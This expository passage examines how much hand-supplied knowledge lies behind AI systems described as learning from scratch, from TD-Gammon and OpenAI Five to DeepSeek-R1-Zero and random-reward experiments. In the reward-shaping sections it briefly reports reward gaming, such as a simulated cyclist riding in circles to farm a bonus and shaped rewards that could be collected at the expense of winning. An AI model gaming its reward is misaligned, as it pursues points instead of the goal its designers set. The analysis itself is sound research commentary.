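A similar dispute in psychology concerned a neural network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented in 1986. It learned from examples to turn English verbs into the past tense, without being programmed with grammatical rules. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued in 1988 that its input features already encoded the distinctions it needed. The regular ending depends on a verb's last sound. It is a "t" sound in "walked", a "d" sound in "jogged" and an extra syllable in "needed". The network received each word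 as overlapping groups of three sounds, with markers for the beginning and end of the word, and its input features included whether a sound uses the voice. It therefore did not have to discover where words end, or that "g" uses the voice and "k" does not.

The network still had to learn which ending goes with which features, but the criticism shows that the absence of written rules is weak evidence of a blank slate. Marcus cites Lachter and Bever alongside a more formal 1992 result by Stuart Geman and colleagues, which he reads as showing that a learner always has some built-in representation. He adds that the choice of representation arguably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

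Backgammon offers a more direct comparison, because Gerald Tesauro built versions of the self-taught program TD-Gammon with and without expert features. The version without them received only a description of the board, but it played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier Tesauro program that learned from expert moves and used handcrafted features. Adding those features to TD-Gammon made it much stronger, and later versions approached the level of the best human players.

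Even the plain description contained a little backgammon knowledge. It used separate inputs for points with one piece and points with at least two, which matters because an opponent can hit a single piece but can't land on two or more. Silver and colleagues group TD-Gammon with earlier self-play programs that used handcrafted input features. That is accurate for the stronger versions, but it leaves out the version that most resembles AlphaGo Zero.

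### Hidden knowledge in simple test problems

Researchers often test learning from scratch in a gridworld, a simple maze of squares. The program receives a number that identifies its square, and it can move north, south, east or west. Szita and Lőrincz argue in *Low-Complexity Modular Policies* that this setup contains a good deal of unacknowledged domain knowledge. A robot in a real maze has to work out its exact position from cameras and movement sensors, and it needs similar information to travel exactly one square north. In a gridworld, the designers have solved these problems before learning starts.

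Szita and Lőrincz compare this with their own program for *Pac-Man*, where the player eats dots in a maze and avoids four ghosts. They openly gave it high-level observations, such as the distance to the nearest ghost, and high-level actions, such as going towards the nearest power dot, which lets the player eat ghosts for a short time. In their view, "go north" and "go towards the nearest power dot" are essentially on the same level. This overstates the similarity a little, since finding the nearest power dot takes a route-planner and going north in a gridworld does not. But they are right that both actions take for granted skills a robot would have to acquire.

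They also tried to separate what the program learned from what they already knew. The program had to choose rules such as "if a ghost is close, run away from it" and decide which should take priority. The table gives average scores on the first level of the game, where the maximum score was 13,900.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ten handwritten rules chosen at random, without learning | 257 |
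| Complete handwritten strategy, without learning | 5,670 |
| Learned choice among randomly generated rules | 6,312 |
| Learned choice among handwritten rules | 7,636 |
| Five people with some experience of such games | 8,064 |

Learning raised the score of the same collection of handwritten rules from 257 to 7,636. Handwritten rules scored about 1,300 points more than randomly generated ones. But even the random rules used the high-level observations and actions, so no version shows how well the program would have done without them.

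The format also limited what the program could learn. Good players wait until all four ghosts are nearby before they eat a power dot, because the fourth ghost is worth 1,600 points. People could see on the screen where all the ghosts were, but the program had no observation that showed how far away the farthest ghost was. It therefore could not learn to wait for the right moment, however long it trained.

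### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A more recent case shows how easily a new network design can get credit for results that come from other parts of a system. In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with 27 million weights. Its brain-inspired design alternates between a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test that Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. HRM had trained on only about 1,000 puzzles.

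ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, checked HRM's result and then replaced parts of the system one at a time. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

HRM's two-module design mattered little. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, even though they had not tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

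HRM feeds its answer back into itself up to 16 times to try to improve it, and this less advertised part of the design mattered more. Allowing one round of improvement during training instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and allowing up to eight passes doubled it. The benefit came mainly from training with repeated passes, since a model trained with up to 16 did over 15 points better on a single pass than a model trained with only one.

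Most of HRM's score also came from training on examples from the test puzzles. Its training data included the example pairs from the 400 puzzles on which Sapient tested it, though not the answers it had to give. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so HRM had learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. Training on the examples is a legitimate way to solve the puzzles, because they are provided for that purpose, but it is a different achievement from learning to reason in general.

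To expand the training data, the designers also made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping their colours. AlphaGo Zero's designers had done much the same with Go positions. ARC Prize found that 300 variants worked almost as well, and that even 30 came within 4% of the best result.

HRM receives a new grid and a label when it solves a puzzle, but not the example pairs. The label identifies the puzzle and how the designers have rotated or recoloured it. During training, the network has to learn which transformation goes with each label, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label was not in its training data. HRM's designers told ARC Prize that giving the network the examples directly worked well with larger collections of puzzles, but that labels worked much better with the small amount of data in ARC.

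Later research found the same dependence in the Tiny Recursive Model, a related system whose paper won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the system reached most of its final accuracy at the first of its repeated steps, and that voting among 1,000 attempts raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points over a single attempt. When the researchers replaced a puzzle's label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero.

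## Shaped rewards, edited environments and scripted behaviour

DQN's designers changed what their program learned by treating a lost life as the end of the game. Designers have intervened much more in longer and more complicated games, by rewarding programs for partial progress, altering the games themselves and, in some cases, leaving certain decisions to ordinary code.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

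A simple example is a program in a corridor of squares numbered 0 to 10. It starts on square 0, loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 points for reaching square 10. Before training, it moves left or right at random and stays put when it walks into the wall behind square 0. It needs 110 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, or about 10,100 in a corridor ten times as long. Until then it loses the same 1 point whichever way it moves, so it can't learn from the rewards that right is better than left. Even when it earns the 100 points, about half the steps before them went the wrong way.

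The problem is far worse in a game such as Dota 2, where a match lasts about 45 minutes and a program may make 20,000 decisions. Discounting adds to it. With the discount factor of 0.9993 that OpenAI used in some of its Dota experiments, a reward for winning 20,000 decisions later is worth less than a millionth of its full value at the first decision.

Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. For each step from s to a new situation s′, the program receives its normal reward plus

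F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises from −10 at the start to 0 at the end, and let γ be 1. A step to the right then earns an extra point and a step to the left loses one. The program gets useful information from its first step, but it can't profit from walking back and forth, because the gains and losses cancel. Every route to the goal earns exactly 10 extra points. When γ is below 1, its place in the formula makes the discounted bonuses cancel in the same way.

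Now suppose the designer simply pays 3 points for each step to the right and forgets to charge for steps to the left.

| Route to the goal | Original reward | With the potential-based bonus | With 3 points per step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there, 10 steps | 90 | 100 | 120 |
| One step back on the way, 12 steps | 88 | 98 | 121 |
| 100 steps back on the way, 210 steps | −110 | −100 | 220 |

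The potential-based bonus adds 10 to every row without changing the ranking, while the careless bonus reverses it. Under the careless bonus, a step back and a step forward together lose 2 points and earn 3, so the best plan is to step back and forth for ever and never reach the goal. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses that are not based on a potential. In one, from 1998, a simulated cyclist received a bonus for riding towards its destination and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

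Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of change except rescaling all the rewards can make a worse behaviour look best. Their guarantee covers only which behaviour is best, not how fast a program will learn or how good it will be when training stops. A badly chosen potential can mislead the program for a long time.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect on every update as using the potentials as the program's first estimates. This makes shaping a clear case of a built-in prior, because the designers rate every situation before learning starts and experience then corrects those ratings.

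### How much a simple hint can do

Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied what happens when ordinary programmers supply such opinions. They recruited 48 computer science students and three experts. The learning programs were very simple. They kept a table with a separate estimate for each action in each situation, so without help they learned nothing from one situation about similar ones.

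In one task, two predators chase a prey around a 20 × 20 grid, and the only reward is 1 point for catching it. The learner's table has about 46 million entries. Sixteen students spent up to 45 minutes on each of three kinds of hint: merging situations they thought equivalent, marking entries as similar so that experience with one partly updated the others, and writing a shaping reward. The researchers later combined each student's similarities and rewards.

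| Hint | Average turns to catch the prey during training | Average turns after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 36.1 |
| Merged situations | 132 | 54.9 |
| Similarities | 110 | 33.0 |
| Shaping reward | 45 | 25.5 |
| Shaping reward and similarities | 37 | 28.6 |

Fourteen of the 16 students wrote essentially the same reward, which encouraged the predators to move towards the prey. This reward cut the average during training by more than two thirds. The difference was much smaller after 100,000 training games, so the reward mainly made learning faster.

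The table somewhat overstates how much the hints helped. Some of the students' programs did between four and 120 times worse than the program without hints. The averages must leave these out, because the five failures among the merged-situation programs alone would have raised that row's average above 132.

In a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, 71% of the students' programs did worse than the one without hints, including 11 of the 16 with shaping rewards. The obvious reward, for moving right towards the princess, doesn't work well because Mario also has to avoid enemies and gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues mainly blame the 45-minute limit, which is plausible because each test took up to half a minute. But the result also shows that a good shaping reward for a complicated game takes real work to design. When a team reports that its program learned from rewards, that work is part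 of what the team supplied.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players control characters called heroes, who collect gold and experience, buy items and fight. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. In April 2019 OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner, Brockman and colleagues write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the program trained by self-play, "without any human gameplay data". They also list in detail what people did put into it.

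The rewards alone make a long list, which the team wrote at the start of the project from its members' knowledge of the game and changed little afterwards.

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Team |
| Change in the main building's health | 5 × fraction of full health | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, depending on the tower | Team |
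| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking the strongest computer-controlled soldiers ("mega creeps") | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Experience | 0.002 per point | Hero |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | Hero |
| Gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | Hero |
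| Change in health | 2 × fraction of full health | Hero |
| Change in mana, the energy for spells | 0.75 × fraction of full mana | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a friendly creep to deny the enemy its value | 0.15 | Hero |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | Hero |

The designers penalised kills because a kill already brings so much gold and experience that they wanted to reduce the total reward. They also subtracted the average reward of the opposing team, because whatever helps one side hurts the other. Finally, they multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, since powerful heroes late in a game would otherwise earn most of the points. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes is therefore worth about 1.3 points instead of 6.

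Another formula determined how far heroes shared their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a setting called team spirit. If one hero earns 1 point and the others nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. At 1, each of the five gets 0.2. The designers started team spirit at 0.3, so that heroes first learned the basics for themselves, and raised it as the team improved.

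Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this shaping lacks the 1999 guarantee. The reward for health behaves roughly like a potential, because a hero who is hurt and then heals regains the reward it lost. The reward for gold does not, because the hero keeps that reward even after losing the gold. In principle, the program could therefore learn to collect points at the expense of winning. There is some evidence that the shaped reward did not fully match winning. A team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made the network win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The designers think training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same.

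To the team's surprise, the program could learn to play decently when rewarded only for winning or losing, but it learned much more slowly than with the table of rewards. The designers tested this on a small scale, and also lengthened the program's horizon for valuing future rewards from three minutes to an hour. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written bot that can defeat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. The test stopped a long way below championship level, and it kept everything else the designers had supplied.

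The other supplied parts included:

- **Scripts.** Hand-written code decided which abilities a hero improved, which items it bought and which it kept ready for use, and it steered the courier. During matches a separate program chose the heroes, using the network's predictions for all 4.9 million possible pairs of teams.
- **Structured input.** Instead of pixels, the network received about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and recent health of every visible unit and the time until a projectile would hit. A person can obtain nearly all of this information, but has to click through menus and move the camera to do so.
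- **Filtered actions.** Simple rules removed many useless choices, for example spells that were not ready.
- **A smaller game.** The program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the designers excluded items that let a player control several units at once.
- **Altered training games.** Heroes started with random changes to their strength, speed and gold. Roshan, a monster that guards valuable items, had anything from almost no health to its full amount, because otherwise the program learned early on never to go near it.

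Some of these parts mattered less than others. Early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. The team penalised heroes for being in the wrong part of the map, to stop all five from crowding together, but the penalty brought little benefit when they tested it. The scripts are harder to assess because Berner and colleagues never fully tested the program without them, though they believe it could eventually have played better that way. When they first gave the network control of "buyback" (paying gold to revive a dead hero at once), it used the option so badly that its whole strategy suffered. They then introduced the change gradually.

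The scripts also qualify the statement about human data. According to a footnote, the program used human games only to choose random variations in the items heroes bought during training. But the acknowledgements thank a writer of Dota 2 guides for "guides and builds", and a build is a plan for which items to buy and abilities to improve. So although the network didn't imitate human games, its heroes bought items from an expert's list.

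OpenAI later trained a second version, called Rerun, from random weights with the final settings. It beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The published figures allow an estimate of how much it played:

56,000 versions × 32 training steps × 983,040 decisions × 0.133 seconds ≈ 7,000 years

This counts each team's side of a game separately. The original OpenAI Five used about five times as much computing as Rerun, a later version that took two months to train. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have started with Rerun, because its settings came from ten months of trial and error on the original.

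### AlphaStar

DeepMind took the opposite approach in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time, and trained its program, AlphaStar, on human games. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. They don't claim that it started from nothing, and they measured what the human games contributed.

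The network first learned to predict what people did in a public collection of recorded games. This training alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, the designers often gave the network a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings, and rewarded it for following that strategy. They also penalised it whenever its move probabilities departed from those of the version that had only imitated people.

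Vinyals and colleagues explain why the human games were necessary. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so it will give them up. To discover that aircraft are good, it would have to take thousands of suitable steps in a row, with about 10^26 possible choices at each one. The human games kept such strategies in use until the program was good enough to benefit from them.

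The program's opponents came from a league. Ordinary self-play can cycle among strategies when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The league therefore included three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league periodically added a frozen copy of an agent as a new opponent, and it had almost 900 players after 44 days. DeepMind (2019) called league training "fully automated", but added that it starts only with agents that have learned from human games.

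The designers compared ways of using human data in shorter training runs with one map and one race. The ratings are on an Elo scale where a program that does nothing scores 0.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from imitated play | 1,400 |
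| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

The game's weakest built-in opponent, "Very Easy", scores 418 on this scale, higher than the version without human games. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when nothing kept the program close to human play, but about 600 with the penalty and the strategies. By comparison, adding the exploiters to the league raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

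AlphaGo Zero took less than a day to overtake a network trained on human games, but that result didn't carry over to StarCraft under these conditions. The runs were short, and a much longer one without human games might have done better. OpenAI Five reached the top of a comparably complicated game without imitation, although its designers provided shaped rewards and scripts instead.

During training, but not in matches, the part of AlphaStar's network that estimated who was winning also received information about the opponent's hidden units. In a separate test against fixed opponents, removing this information cut the win rate from 82% to 22%.

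### Diamonds in Minecraft

In April 2025, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Nature* that DreamerV3 had learned to find diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch without human data or curricula" (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). They believe no earlier algorithm had done this. A curriculum is a planned series of increasingly difficult tasks.

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated world made of blocks. Diamonds lie deep underground, and to get them the player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a third. DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own play and practises inside it on imagined sequences about 15 steps long.

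The *Nature* paper discloses several aids, and the earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail. The program received 1 point the first time in each game that it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot and the diamond itself. It also gained or lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it gained or lost. Besides a small picture of the scene, the network received a count of every item it was carrying and the highest count it had reached for each, which showed the milestones it had passed.

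The designers also simplified the controls. A single action crafted an item, so the program did not have to arrange the ingredients. Blocks broke faster than in the normal game, where a player may have to hold down a button for hundreds of steps. Holding it that long is very hard for a program that picks its actions partly at random. With a 95% chance of continuing at each step, it would last 200 steps only about once in 28,000 attempts. The designers also extended each jump command so that it worked reliably. Finally, they stopped the game from ending as soon as the program broke diamond ore, because it had often ended before the program could pick up the diamond.

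Hafner and colleagues call the rewards "sparse", and 12 points is few for a game of up to 36,000 steps, but the milestones cover the whole route to a diamond. A program rewarded only for diamonds would get no signal that a wooden pickaxe is more useful than a pile of dirt. Since each milestone is rewarded only once per game, the program can't collect points in a loop, as it could in the corridor. "Without curricula" is accurate in the sense that nobody changed the task as the program improved, but the list of milestones gave the program some of the guidance a curriculum would have given.

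DreamerV3 found a diamond in all ten training runs, with the same settings that it used for more than 150 other tasks. Three other learning programs, PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA, attempted the same task and never found one, although the designers had tuned Rainbow and IMPALA for it. DreamerV3 scored 9.1 points on average, and IMPALA, the best of the others, scored 7.1. The milestones and the easier controls can't explain that difference, so it is evidence of the algorithm's strength. But the experiments that removed parts of DreamerV3 tested only the algorithm, so they don't show how it would have done without those aids.

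At the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of games, according to the preprint. Each run lasted 100 million steps. The *Nature* paper gives this as about 100 days of game time, but at 20 steps per second it is 58 days. Scientific American (2025) reported that the program needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, while expert players need 20 to 30 minutes. Nine days is also how long a whole run took on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once.

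An earlier program, VPT, had collected diamonds after imitating recordings of people playing with a mouse and keyboard. It used 720 graphics processors for nine days. DreamerV3 needed far less computing and no recordings, but it had simplified crafting, which VPT did not.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap went back to recorded play for the next version, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It learned to obtain diamonds by training inside a world model built from recordings, without practising in the game. When the researchers tested it in the real game, a series of prompts directed it through the intermediate tasks.

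## Language models described as learning from zero data

In AlphaGo Zero, "zero" meant that the program used no human games, and its network started with random weights. Since 2025, researchers have also applied the word to language models that had already been trained on trillions of words of human text. *LongZero* (2026) traces learning "without human data" from AlphaGo Zero to these models, and *MM-Zero* (2026) describes language-model agents that "self-evolve from scratch with little to no data". In these names, "zero" refers only to the data the designers left out of the last stage of training.

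In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Researchers call the result a base model. Developers then usually train it on worked solutions to problems, and then with reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek left out the worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model generated 16 answers to each question. Code rewarded answers that were correct, and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The learning algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

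Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If four of the 16 answers receive 1 point and the rest receive 0, A is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive A more probable and those in answers with a negative A less probable. If all 16 answers get the same reward, A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

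The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right. DeepSeek-V3-Base started at 15.6% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. If every question had that chance of success, about 93% of groups of 16 would contain at least one right answer. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10^25 attempts.

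Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, often after the word "wait". Nobody had trained it on examples of these behaviors at that stage.

People supplied the questions and a way to mark the answers. The project's training data for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics questions with answers, 17,000 programming problems with hidden tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to mark automatically.

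The 14.8 trillion tokens of text used to train the base model were by far the largest part of what R1-Zero was given. The text came from web pages and e-books and included a good deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it contained "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The same paper describes R1-Zero as exploring ways of reasoning "independent of human priors", which is true only if "human priors" means the worked solutions that DeepSeek skipped.

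The choice of base model made a large difference. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights consistently failed to improve much on AIME. Guo and colleagues recommend large base models to anyone who wants to test "RL from scratch", even though a base model has already been pretrained.

DeepSeek also ran a control with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training text could not have included that model's output. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, while the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9%. R1-Zero's style of reasoning therefore did not have to come from other reasoning models, though it could still have come from people. Qwen2-Math-7B had only 7 billion weights, so DeepSeek's own small models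 probably did not fail just because of their size, and the text used in pretraining seems to matter too.

DeepSeek, inspired by AlphaGo, also tried Monte Carlo tree search but did not get it to work for training. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the team found it hard to train a network to evaluate unfinished answers. In R1-Zero, the base model's knowledge of how people write solutions limited the attempts to plausible ones, which is part of what search does in Go.

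### Models that generate their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also removed the human-written questions. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one language model both to write small programming puzzles and to solve them. The table shows one round of training.

| Step | What happens | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The model writes a first stock of puzzles | A pretrained model, and one example program that returns its input unchanged |
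| Propose | The model writes a short program and an input for it | Three types of puzzle, written instructions, and a request to differ from earlier puzzles |
| Validate | Python runs the program twice and records the output | Python, a list of forbidden packages, and a rule against programs with random results |
| Solve | The model tries to answer the puzzle | A required format for reasoning and answers |
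| Check | Python tests the answer | A separate checking procedure for each type of puzzle |
| Reward | Code scores the puzzle and the answer | The formulas, and penalties for bad formatting |
| Update | Reinforcement learning changes the weights | The learning algorithm |

For example, the model might write a program that adds up the squares of a list of numbers, with the input 1, 2, 3. Python runs it and gets 14. In a deduction puzzle, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 14. In an abduction puzzle, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces 14. An answer of 3, 2, 1 would also be correct, because Python runs the program on the proposed input and checks only the result. In an induction puzzle, the model sees several inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program.

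The solver earns 1 point for a right answer. The reward for writing the puzzle depends on the solver's average success rate, r̄, over several attempts:

reward = 1 − r̄, or 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1

A puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one it gets right in seven of eight gets 0.125. Zhao and colleagues write that this favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to puzzles the solver rarely gets right.

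The best 7-billion-weight version started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had specialised in programming. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human questions, scored 48.6. This is good evidence that a model can do without a collection of human questions at this stage of training. The results table lists the amount of data as 0, but that excludes all the text used to train Qwen.

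The gains also depended on the base model. The same procedure added 13.2 points to a Qwen coding model with 14 billion weights, 5.7 points to one with 3 billion, and 3.2 points to Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

Later systems replaced Python with other ways to check answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes R-Zero as improving "from scratch" by having one copy of a model set problems for another. R-Zero has no outside check on the answers. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), it treats the model's most common answer as correct, so it rewards mistakes that the model makes consistently.

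J-Zero extends the method to tasks without a single right answer, such as open-ended writing. Its judge is an existing model already trained to score answers, so the system inherits knowledge from two pretrained models. The judge then learns from pairs of answers whose ranking the designers fixed in advance. For example, they assume that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. Chu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the changing judge.

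| System | What "zero" leaves out | Starting weights | What judges the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games | Random | The rules of Go |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Worked solutions | Pretrained | Answer keys and program tests |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Worked solutions and human questions | Pretrained | Python |
| R-Zero | Worked solutions and human questions | Pretrained | A vote among the model's own answers |
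| J-Zero | Worked solutions and human questions | Pretrained | A second pretrained model |

### Knowledge inherited from human writing

Designers deliberately wrote AlphaGo Zero's rules engine and OpenAI Five's item lists, and could describe them. Silver and colleagues listed AlphaGo Zero's domain knowledge in four points. Nobody chose a base model's knowledge item by item, and nobody could list all the knowledge in 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Testing the effect of one piece of knowledge by removing it and repeating the pretraining would also be very expensive. Researchers therefore mostly compare existing base models, which differ in many ways at once.

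Inherited knowledge also makes the replacement test misleading. DeepSeek could move its method from algebra to chemistry by changing little more than the questions, because the base model had trained on text about both. The ease of that move reflects how much the text covers, and is little evidence of how well the method would work in a field nobody has written about. The text may also include the questions used to test the model, with their answers, whereas the rules of Go include no examples of good play.

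Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a "zero" method that starts from a base model needs human writing about the subject, or about something close to it. Many more fields have such writing than have a rules engine, so the method may be more widely useful.

### Training with random rewards

If the base model contributes most of the ability, the rewards might matter less than they seem to. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular model in reasoning research. They trained copies of it on the same questions with different rewards, then tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

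| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But two other model families, Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, mostly gained little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

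Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

The team then produced the habit without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points but cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. So getting the Qwen model to use a method it had already learned was enough to produce a large gain.

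### Clipping, contamination or a strong base model

GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so random rewards should raise the probability of any given answer as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a limit on how far one batch of answers can change the model, keeps these changes from cancelling out. Suppose the limit is 20% of a token's current probability. A token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, and the algorithm stops raising it. A token with a probability of 85% would reach its limit at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its increases. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends to write.

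To test the idea, the team removed clipping in three ways. With clipping, random rewards increased both the use of code and the score. Without it, the score did not reliably improve within 650 steps, and repeated runs went up or down by chance. Shao and colleagues still left the exact mechanism to future work in 2025, but their revised version of February 2026 gives clipping as the explanation.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama 3.1 completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. On a test published after the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence that its training text included MATH-500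 problems.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, and random rewards made training unstable. They conclude that contamination, not a strong base model, explains the gains. This conclusion goes a little too far, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. For example, a habit that helps with geometry may not help with multiplying fractions.

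Some of the gain may also come from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format made the base Qwen model do much worse, and that much of the apparent benefit of training was just adaptation to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several papers, including that of Shao and colleagues. They argue that training should at least beat what the base model can do with a better prompt, which requires no training.

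A third group of researchers credits the strength of the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they argue that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything, and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The researchers believe that their training questions were not contaminated, because none of the datasets is listed as a source for Qwen2.5-Math. But a published list cannot rule out copies on ordinary web pages or show whether the model had seen the test problems.

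*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens instead of real problems. In one version, an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, and in the other the model saw only the string. The two versions produced sharply different results, and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. The researchers think the instruction prompts the model to do something mathematical, which random updates can then reinforce. In another test, two versions of OLMo 2 trained on identical answers and identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Since everything else was the same, that difference must come from the models.

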